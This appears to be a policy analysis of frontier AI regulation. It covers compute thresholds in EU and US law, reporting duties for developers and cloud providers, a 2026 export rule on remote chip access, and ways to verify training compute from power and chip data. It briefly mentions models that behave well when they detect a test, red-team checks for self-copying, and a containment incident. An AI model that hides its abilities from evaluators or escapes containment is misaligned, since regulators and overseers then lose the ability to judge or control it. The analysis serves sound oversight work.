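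Representatives of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new wording on containing models, prompted by the break-in at Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The legislation tracker LegiScan lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*FRONTIER Act*).

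If it passes, the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 and RAISE as targets of that clause. As a result, some companies that must now meet California's main duties would fall into the federal bill's lowest tier. A developer that earned $600 million last year and spent $900 million on AI development over three years would be one of them, because it has spent too little to be in a higher tier. A company that spent $12 billion but sold almost nothing would also be in the lowest tier, because the higher ones require revenue as well as spending. That seems a poor result, because a laboratory that relies on investors' money can train just as dangerous a model as one with customers.

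All of these tests leave out specialised models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that only forecasts weather, plays chess or transcribes speech is outside the rules for general-purpose models even if its training used 10^24 FLOP. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks. A protein model like AlphaFold 2 would fall outside them because it is specialised, and also because it was trained with too little compute.

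The European test also depends on whether a model is or will be on the European market. A model used only inside a company can count, for example if that use is essential to a service the company sells, but the Act's definition leaves out models still in research or prototyping. A developer that plans to sell its model in Europe therefore has duties from the start of the main training run, while one that never plans to may have none, even if its experiments are dangerous.

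The rules also leave out most companies that modify other companies' models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so another company could fine-tune it with three times the compute of the EU's systemic-risk threshold without taking on those duties.

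### Why lawmakers use compute

Nobody can directly measure the danger of a model that does not yet exist. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues argue that training compute is the best available substitute because it tends to rise with a model's ability and a developer can estimate it before training. It is also objective, and an authority can check it afterwards. An authority that knows about a run in advance can ask for safeguards while the developer still has time to add them.

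The compute test is also easy to apply. A small developer can confirm that it is exempt by multiplying three numbers, whereas a thorough test for dangerous abilities needs specialists and a finished model. The Commission prefers compute to parameter or token counts alone because compute combines both, although it calls compute an imperfect proxy.

Pistillo and colleagues want lawmakers to treat the threshold as a filter that flags models for closer examination without settling whether they are dangerous. If it flags a harmless model, the developer only has to do some evaluations and write a report. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because then nobody outside the company may examine it.

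Any fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just below it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, notes that most risks vary continuously while thresholds divide developers sharply. In the example, cutting the training data by a tenth would bring the total, including post-training, down to about 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would avoid every American duty that depends on the threshold, while the predicted loss, by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, would rise by only about 0.002.

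### How a fixed number goes out of date

As developers train with more compute, a fixed compute threshold covers more models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts the EU's fixed threshold with training compute, which doubles every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in 20 months, enough to go from the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the American threshold of 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 of them will exceed 10^26. These are median forecasts, and the paper projects that the number of models added each year will grow.

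Counts of existing models are much lower. In May 2026, CSIS found three models above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's database (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. It concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only two developers, OpenAI and xAI. This is almost certainly an undercount. The database can include only models whose compute somebody has estimated. None of the three models is from Google or Anthropic, yet a tenth of the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 FLOP in under four weeks at the speed assumed above.

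Better training methods cause the opposite problem by letting developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed halved each year, a developer in 2029 could match a 2026 model trained with 10^26 FLOP using only 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, which is far below the American threshold and just above the European one. The small open model OLMo 3.1 Think matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks, which suggests that such gains are real. A fixed threshold can therefore cover many new models that are no longer near the frontier while missing capable ones that were trained efficiently.

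Early thresholds were also based on the assumption that most of a model's ability came from its initial training run. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says they would therefore have missed the first reasoning models, which developers made by adding large-scale reinforcement learning to an existing model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise says that reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model have become more important relative to initial training. The Commission and the FRONTIER Act now both count reinforcement learning, but none of the tests in the table counts the compute that customers use after release.

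That omission matters because a user can get better answers from a weaker model by using more computing power for inference, such as by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times and combine the results. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in one that makes heavy use of inference. Those figures are illustrative, but *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at Google DeepMind, gives measured cases. It reports that a new inference technique let a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters perform on a par with OpenAI's larger o3-mini. Even training the Qwen model on 36 trillion tokens, the most in any of the Commission's examples, would take only 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the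 generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Goemans and colleagues accept that inference can replace training only up to a point, and the user needs the extra computation for every task. Running thousands of cyberattacks this way would take a lot of chips, which a cloud company might notice, but producing a single dangerous design would require the extra computation only once.

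Giving a model tools improves its performance further. In 2024 Google DeepMind connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger to create Big Sleep, the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Goemans and colleagues also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025. Once people know how to build such a system, others can copy it cheaply. Specialised data can matter even more than tools. The paper cites earlier research which found that specialised datasets can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP and the right secret data could therefore perform its specialised task as well as one trained with 10^26.

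Training compute is still relevant despite these examples. Goemans and colleagues think tools add most when the underlying model is already strong, and they want rules for companies and whole systems as well as for models. Ansari also concludes that compute thresholds remain useful as a first filter but capture little of what happens after training. The evidence is a much stronger argument against a law that treats everything below the threshold as safe than against one that uses the threshold to decide where to look first.

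### Changing the number

The simplest fix is to update the threshold, but people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has long warned about AI's dangers, also supported a revision. Based on the count in CSIS's report, raising the threshold to 10^26 would have excluded about fifteen of the eighteen models that were above the existing one in May 2026.

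The Commission can make the change itself but has moved slowly. Its priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Ansari's survey from September 2026 still gives the threshold as 10^25.

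The FRONTIER Act would require a new under secretary of commerce to review its thresholds at least every two years. The under secretary would have to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, which would often be a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill allows only increases. If a new method made 5 × 10^25 FLOP enough to train a dangerous model, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold.

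An early version of California's SB 53 would have had the attorney general report on risks from smaller developers, but the state could not have covered them without the legislature's agreement. CSIS calls this slower but more democratic than the European arrangement. Training compute is doubling every six months, however, so compute at the frontier would grow 16-fold if a legislature took two years to set a new threshold. A reasonable division would be for elected representatives to decide which dangers justify coverage and for an agency to raise or lower the threshold, with the legislature able to overrule it.

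A law could also set the threshold relative to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of its compute. This would keep the number of covered models manageable as developers trained larger ones. But a model does not become safer because somebody trains a bigger one. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon in 2026, it can still do so in 2028, when the threshold may have risen too high to cover it.

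### Testing what models can do

A capability test addresses the danger more directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* would cover any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Because it includes systems, this definition could cover a modest model combined with powerful tools. Its weaknesses are that the threshold still shifts as the best systems improve, and that an authority can apply it only once there is something to test. Häggström's worry that a model may behave well because it detects a test also applies here, since a developer that wanted to avoid regulation would benefit from a low score.

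The EU combines the two approaches. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer may rebut this by showing, with benchmark results or forecasts, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Promising good safeguards is not enough, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that the model poses none. The Commission can also designate a capable model below the threshold, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest.

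This arrangement uses compute before training and capability once there is a model to examine, which is when each measure works best. It also demands more of the authority, which must judge technical arguments from companies that know their models far better than it does. That may be feasible with 18 models above the threshold, but with the 165 forecast for 2028, the Commission would have to rely heavily on the developers' own tests unless it raised the threshold or hired many more specialists.

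### Covering companies instead of models

Some critics would stop defining coverage by model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers may soon update their models continually, leaving no single finished model for a law to cover. It proposes regulating the leading companies as organisations instead. Their duties could then extend to internal experiments, monitoring and inference, which a test based on single models handles badly. This approach would be better suited to incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face.

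Michigan's House Bill 4668, which has not passed, would cover a model that cost over $5 million in compute if its developer had also spent over $100 million on computing for its models in the previous year. CSIS thinks this combination may be aimed at DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million, because the $100 million threshold would include spending on the many experiments that led to a cheap final run.

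A test of company size can also miss dangerous models. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered, and the same objection applies to a test of revenue or spending. The FRONTIER Act is a compromise that applies its company-size tiers only to developers that have trained a large model. This excludes big retailers and banks, but the tiers therefore have all the problems of the 10^26 threshold.

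### The burden on small developers

A threshold burdens small developers more when it costs less to reach. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed used above, 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million, 10^25 about $14 million and 10^23 about $139,000. Few university groups or new companies will reach 10^26 by accident, but many could afford 10^23, where the EU's basic duties begin. The Commission had proposed a lower threshold for those duties and raised it after a public consultation, because the models below 10^23 in its sample came from academic groups and research non-profits.

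It also lets small developers skip the technical documentation if they release a model openly and free of charge, unless the model poses systemic risk. The one-third rule protects people who adapt existing models. The American FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with later modifications, and is less clear about whether a small company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's 10^26 model becomes a frontier developer itself. The bill leaves the criteria for substantial modifications to the under secretary, who could settle the matter by regulation.

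Sponsors of the bill present its narrow reach as an advantage. Representative Scott Franklin said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it focuses on a "handful of companies". A narrow reach makes sense for audits and continuous assessment, whose cost could put a small developer out of business but would be negligible for a company spending $10 billion. Cost is a weaker reason to exempt anyone from the cheapest duties. A developer's small size doesn't help a person harmed by its model, and a developer that can spend $139 million on a training run can afford to report it to an authority.

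Developers below the threshold are harder to oversee, because requiring them all to report would cover thousands of harmless projects. EU law lets the Commission designate a dangerous model individually without burdening other developers, but the Commission must first know that the model exists.

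## Requiring reports from developers and cloud providers

An authority can learn about a training run from the developer or from the compute provider that rents out the chips. The developer knows much more about the model but has more reason to leave things out. The provider sees little of what its customer is doing, though it normally knows who is paying and how many chips they use. The European Union requires developers to report. The newest American rule imposes duties on chip exporters and data centres, and only for export control.

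The timing of a report limits what the authority can do with it. Before training, a developer can describe only its plans, but the authority still has time to ask for safeguards. During training, the developer can report unexpected abilities or a failure of containment. Full test results come last, when staff may already be using the model, which would be too late for an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face.

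### What developers had to report

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was the main American attempt to collect such reports. It covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. According to the Commerce Department's notice in the Federal Register (2024), developers had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from attack, who held each model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they guarded those weights. They also had to share information about safety or national security, including the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Relevant tests examined, among other things, whether a model could help with biological weapons, attack software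 or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prepare American industry to meet national defence needs. Under the Act, officials can demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, partly to study whether industry is ready. The Commerce Department therefore justified safety reports mainly as a way to learn whether defence manufacturers could rely on AI models. Its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, also cited possible misuse by foreign adversaries and non-state actors. This gave the government a workable basis for collecting information, but not for refusing permission for a training run.

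In January 2024 the bureau sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed requiring regular reports. *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, gives the thresholds as 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster with fast networking. Companies would have reported each quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. According to *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, they would also have had to answer the bureau's questions. A company that no longer met the thresholds would have had to confirm in seven quarterly reports that nothing had changed.

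The six-month forecast was important because a large training run can be shorter than a quarter. Suppose a developer decided in early April to start a 28-day run immediately. The run would have ended in May, but the developer would not have had to report it until after the quarter closed in June. A duty to notify the bureau before starting would have told it about such runs in advance, but would have meant more paperwork for companies that often change their plans.

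The cluster threshold was also high. It takes about 101,000 H100s at peak speed to reach 10^20 FLOP per second. A cluster a quarter of that size, running at 40% of peak speed, could complete 10^26 FLOP in less than four months, but its owner would not have had to report it. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) made the same criticism of the executive order's threshold in *Governing Through the Cloud*, though they thought it would still help the government find the most important companies.

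The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will, and to include supporting information. The Commission can also request the developer's technical documentation, including how much compute and time training took. It publishes a list of models with systemic risk but must protect trade secrets in doing so.

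The Act does not require quarterly forecasts, a register of clusters, or reports from cloud companies on their customers' training runs. The Commission therefore depends on developers to recognise that they have crossed the threshold and to report it. That may work for a well-known company with a large legal department, but it is less reliable for a developer that the Commission has never heard of.

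### What a cloud company can add

Governments already use private companies as intermediaries in other industries. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks look for signs of money laundering. Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed that compute providers do something similar for frontier AI, in four roles:

- **Securing:** The provider protects models and data from theft.
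- **Record keeping:** It keeps information about customers and their use of chips, which investigators can consult after an incident.
- **Verification:** It compares a customer's account of its work with the evidence. A customer that claims to be training several small models, for instance, should not be using a whole cluster for one large run.
- **Enforcement:** It withholds chips from a customer that breaks the rules, for example by failing to notify the government of a large run.

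Heim and colleagues thought that cloud providers should often keep their records and release them only in response to a legal demand. Automatic reports would be reserved for cases such as very large training runs. This would limit how much information the government accumulates about cloud customers, but officials would have to know when to request records.

Know-your-customer rules, which come from banking, require a provider to establish who its customer is and sometimes what the customer is doing. Microsoft had already suggested applying them to AI when Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out a version for the US government. Their version would apply only above a compute threshold, initially around the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.

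Under this scheme, the provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation and the names of its directors. It would also identify the beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it, and check all this information against government registers. The customer would describe in general terms how it planned to use the chips, and the provider would watch for use that didn't match that description. The provider would report customers with a "high-risk" profile to the government. Warning signs would include unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, or a request for much more compute than developers normally used for the most advanced models.

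Providers can estimate a customer's compute from the chip-hours on its bill. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off any customer that reached it without completing the checks. If the provider assumed peak speed, a customer with 100,000 H100s would trigger the warnings after about 6 and 9 days and reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP after about 12. The provider would probably know about such a customer much earlier, because customers usually negotiate orders of this size with its sales staff.

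Bills are only a crude guide to the size of a model. At 40% of peak speed, the same customer would need 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Egan and Heim also point out that experiments and repeated attempts can bring a developer's total use to two to four times what the training run itself takes. A customer that had used 10^26 FLOP might therefore have used only a quarter to a half of that to train its model. The provider also cannot tell from a bill which data or safety tests the customer used. Its report is therefore best treated as a reason to question the developer.

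### Lessons from banks

Banks' experience suggests that a reporting rule achieves little until regulators enforce it. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, but it also led customers to become more evasive.

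Some bank customers evaded reporting of transactions above $10,000 a day by splitting them into smaller ones, known as structuring. A developer could do the same with compute by dividing a project among several providers. Heim and colleagues doubted that this would be practical for the next generation of models. They assumed that each new generation needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, the developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each.

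This is reassuring for a 10^27 FLOP run when the threshold is 10^26, but less so for smaller runs. A developer could split a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP between just two providers, each supplying 7.5 × 10^25. Training across two companies' data centres would be slower and harder, though perhaps not enough to deter someone determined to avoid scrutiny.

In that example, both providers would have issued the 50% warning, so they could detect the customer if they shared customer information. Competition law may discourage rival companies from doing so, and Egan and Heim wanted the government to clarify what it would allow. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. If the developer used a different shell company with each provider, this method would not help unless the providers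 first traced both companies to the same owner.

### The proposal for foreign customers

Executive Order 14110 gave compute providers a narrower role than either paper recommended. It directed the Commerce Department to require American providers to report when a foreign customer used their services to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president control dealings with foreign persons during a declared national emergency.

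In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those that rented very little. Heim and colleagues report that critics thought this would do little against cyberattacks and would harm privacy and the competitiveness of American cloud companies. Providers would not have had to report American developers' training runs. Those developers were supposed to report their own, but the order specified no way to check their reports.

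Neither proposal was final when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two months earlier, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the quarterly reports as a proposal. The revocation removed the instruction to require those reports but left the Defense Production Act unchanged. The checks on foreign customers were also based on an order Trump had issued in January 2021, which told the Commerce Department to have cloud companies verify customers' identities as a defence against cyberattacks. Biden's order had added the reports on AI training, which lost their basis when it was revoked.

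| Duty | Who reports | Threshold | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reports on models | Developers | 10^26 operations | Quarterly, with six months of plans | Still a proposal when the order ended |
| US reports on clusters | Owners of clusters | 10^20 operations per second | Quarterly, with six months of plans | Still a proposal when the order ended |
| US reports on foreign customers | Compute providers | 10^26 operations by a foreign customer | When such training occurs | Still a proposal when the order ended |
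| EU notification | Developers | 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that the model will reach it | In force |

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Under American export restrictions on AI chips, Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. The bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014.

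In 2023, Egan and Heim recommended closing part of the gap. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers because they thought it would drive those customers to other suppliers and leave the United States with less information. A provider can withdraw cloud access at any time, which a government can't do with an exported chip. They therefore proposed requiring licences only for large amounts of compute provided to customers on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions.

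The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, covers any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Suppliers need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they have "knowledge" that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide these companies with a significant volume of computing power. The bureau will decide applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in an online shop, are exempt.

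Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. TPP is the measure of chip performance in US export rules, roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,830. The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s.

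That is a small cluster for frontier training. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the rate in the earlier threshold example, 758 of them would need about ten and a half years to complete a 10^26 FLOP run and just over a year to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The low figure makes more sense given the rule's purpose, because the bureau is also concerned about foreign companies running finished models for military or intelligence work.

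The threshold is a rate, so the length of the rental makes no difference. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for years and remain below it, but renting 800 would exceed it from the first hour. The rule also adds up computing power across linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator offered such customers 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, the total would be about 14.2 million TPP, whereas three independent sites would be counted separately, at about 4.7 million each.

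This definition covers splitting one cluster among several buildings to avoid reporting. It seems less suited to a customer that rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, because the operators would not share resources or replicate data. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and how the total is calculated. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, so the bureau may still change them.

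A supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking about its customers, because American export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries must investigate their customers, including whether people in the listed countries indirectly own or control them. In effect, the rule has created a know-your-customer duty for part of the cloud market.

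The duty to get a licence continues after the sale. If a data centre in Norway bought chips for European customers and later rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator would need a licence, even if another firm had imported the chips. Putting American chips into foreign-made servers does not avoid the requirement, because the rule has no exemption for products with only a small share of American content.

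Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to the listed companies have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a licence. If they continue without one after that date, they face future export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Recipients with American parent companies are exempt if the supplier reports the shipment.

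### What a domestic safety rule would change

The remote-access rule, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, supports export controls. It aims to prevent companies from getting around chip restrictions through third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The title uses the Trump administration's official term for AI.

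As a result, the rule's coverage has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A data centre needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese bank for a customer-service chatbot, but the rule wouldn't require an American company or its cloud provider to tell the bureau about training a model with 10^27 FLOP in Texas.

A safety rule would need to cover customers based on what they might train, regardless of where they are headquartered. It would count total operations as well as chips in use, since a cluster of any size can pass 10^26 FLOP if it runs for long enough. Most developers would probably need to file only a report rather than obtain a licence. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on frontier models, would provide part of this by requiring developers to report on their models and on serious incidents.

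Compute providers could supply the missing check. Heim and colleagues suggest that before giving a developer enough chips for a very large run, a provider could demand proof that the developer has notified the government. The government would then learn about the run before it began. This would probably require new legislation, because the emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal apply to foreign persons, and Heim and colleagues thought the Defense Production Act inadequate for continuing oversight of domestic customers.

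Outside cloud providers could not check reports from companies that use their own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, had just under half of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025, so outside providers could check reports on only about that share. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would mostly be reporting on themselves. Even a separate provider may not be independent, because some cloud companies have invested heavily in the developers that rent from them. Heim and colleagues warn that both sides then have a reason to collude on false reports, and suggest extra outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers.

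### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Cloud companies promise their customers confidentiality, and some have designed services so that even their own staff can't see a customer's data. Customers may object if these companies start reporting on them to a government. Both papers respond that the provider can count chips and check identities without reading any code or data. European privacy law also protects people much more strongly than companies.

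That reply is convincing for most of the information, but the checks would still involve some personal data. Egan and Heim's list includes home addresses, dates of birth and identity numbers for owners and key staff. Collecting these from a few dozen companies is much less intrusive than identifying every foreign cloud customer, which the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. A compute threshold therefore protects privacy as well as saving money.

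Foreign customers also have reason to worry that a government could use safety reports for espionage. Heim and colleagues mention a Chinese law that requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and American surveillance orders that gave officials access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. European judges have also struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues propose that American providers report on customers from allied countries to those customers' own governments, which could then share some of the information. This could work between allies but offers little to a Chinese developer, or to an American one renting chips in China.

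The most sensitive part of a developer's report is probably the plan for the next six months. A competitor that obtained it would learn when the developer intended to train its next models and on what scale, and a spy would learn how the developer guarded the weights. The Commerce Department would have kept the quarterly reports confidential under the Defense Production Act, which is a good answer to the complaint about trade secrets, provided that the department can protect its own computers.

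But secrecy also keeps the reports from the public, who can't help decide how much risk is acceptable if only an export-control office may read them. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments gather anonymous totals of compute use to guide policy. People could learn something about cloud computing in general from published totals, but so few companies may train frontier models that each could subtract its own figure and guess the others'. It would be more useful to disclose each training run above the threshold after a delay, with its approximate size and a summary of the safety tests, and to keep the security arrangements and future plans secret. The EU's public list of models is a small step in this direction.

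Cost is a weaker objection to reports on the largest training runs. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022, but banks have to check millions of customers. A cloud company would have only a handful whose training runs exceed 10^26 FLOP. Even if a developer hired ten people for the paperwork at an assumed $300,000 each, the $3 million bill would be about 2% of the $139 million cost of renting chips for a run of that size. Smaller cloud companies could find the checks harder to afford, and Heim and colleagues worry that this would strengthen the biggest providers.

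The remote-access rule affects much smaller customers. At $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $13 million a year, which many ordinary businesses can afford. Data centres abroad will have to trace the ownership of customers that could never afford to train a frontier model.

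## Checking the reports against data centres and chips

A developer could report that a training run took 9 × 10^25 FLOP when it took twice as much. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computer scientist Samar Ansari found that the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and Britain's voluntary scheme all relied on companies' own figures, and that none had an independent technical way to check them. Evidence for such a check does exist in chip sales, electricity supply, the building's cooling needs, and the counters on chips that track how hard they work.

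Verification means checking a report against independent evidence of this kind. Ansari uses published research to sort 20 hardware-level measures by readiness. "Currently deployable" measures have working prototypes or are already in use. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Measures that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to being built.

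| Check | Who would have to cooperate | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trade data on chips | Customs authorities | Currently deployable |
| Register of individual chips | Chip designers, foundries and buyers | Near-term |
| Power use | Utilities or data centre owners | Currently deployable for rough estimates, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Billing records | Cloud companies | Currently deployable |
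| Site inspection | Data centre owners and, abroad, their governments | Currently deployable |
| Chip location checks | Chip designers and owners | Near-term in software |
| Meters that count operations on the chip | Chip designers and foundries | Requires R&D |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Developers | Requires R&D |

### Chip sales, electricity and satellite images

An authority can use sales records to work out the most computing a company could have done. A register would give every advanced chip an identity number and track it from the factory to the scrapyard. If a developer declared 50,000 chips but the register showed that it controlled 200,000, the authority would know to ask about the other 150,000. A register is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants American export officials to build one using what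 chipmakers know about their customers. The register could still lose track of smuggled chips, and it would not show what any chip was computing.

Electricity provides a second estimate. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, by multiplying the number sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. If a country's known data centres drew far less power than its chip purchases implied, it would have idle chips, missing chips or undeclared sites. Utilities already meter large customers, so an authority could order them to hand over the figures. But climate simulations and financial models also run on large clusters, and their monthly electricity totals look much the same as those for AI.

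Satellite images are useful for checking sites abroad because they require nobody's cooperation. AI data centres produce so much heat that their cooling equipment extends outside the buildings. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and estimate the site's power from them, as TechSpot explains. They also use permits and company disclosures, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Their database began with 13 large American sites, which held about 15% of the AI chips delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It has since grown to 99 sites. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method does not explain how to analyse the images, so an authority would need its own analysts. Images can't show what the chips are doing, and work spread over many sites is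 harder to observe.

### From electrical power to a training run

Suppose the evidence indicates that a data centre can draw 130 megawatts. According to Epoch AI, a site's total power is 20% to 50% higher than the power that goes to its computing equipment. If the overhead is 30%, this site has 100 megawatts for computing.

The next step is to divide that by the power each chip needs. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska runs 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power, or about 1,190 watts each. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts and 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 give a similar figure of about 1,090 watts. At the Omaha ratio, 100 megawatts would run about 84,000 H100-equivalents.

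Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds. If the chips work for 70% of that time and each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as in the earlier examples, the largest training run they could complete is

$$84{,}000 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (7.776 \times 10^{6}) \times 0.7 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Every input is uncertain. The table's low estimate assumes that the site has only H100s, at 1,275 watts per chip. The high estimate assumes chips two years newer than Omaha's. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, which halves the power per H100-equivalent in about two years. Epoch AI also reports that data centres use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, and the table uses this range as the share of time the chips work. The range for the share of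 peak speed is an assumption.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 87 MW | 100 MW | 108 MW |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 1,275 W | 1,190 W | 608 W |
| H100-equivalents | 68,000 | 84,000 | 178,000 |
| Share of time in use | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Share of peak speed | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Largest run in 90 days | 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

The high estimate is almost six times the low one. Even the low estimate is far above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the Commission would have good reason to ask who uses the site. An American regulator with a threshold of 10^26 could not be sure that the site could reach it. The high estimate could also be too low, because some developers train partly with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's note *Largest AI Data Center* lists an H100's peak 8-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the 16-bit speed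 used here.

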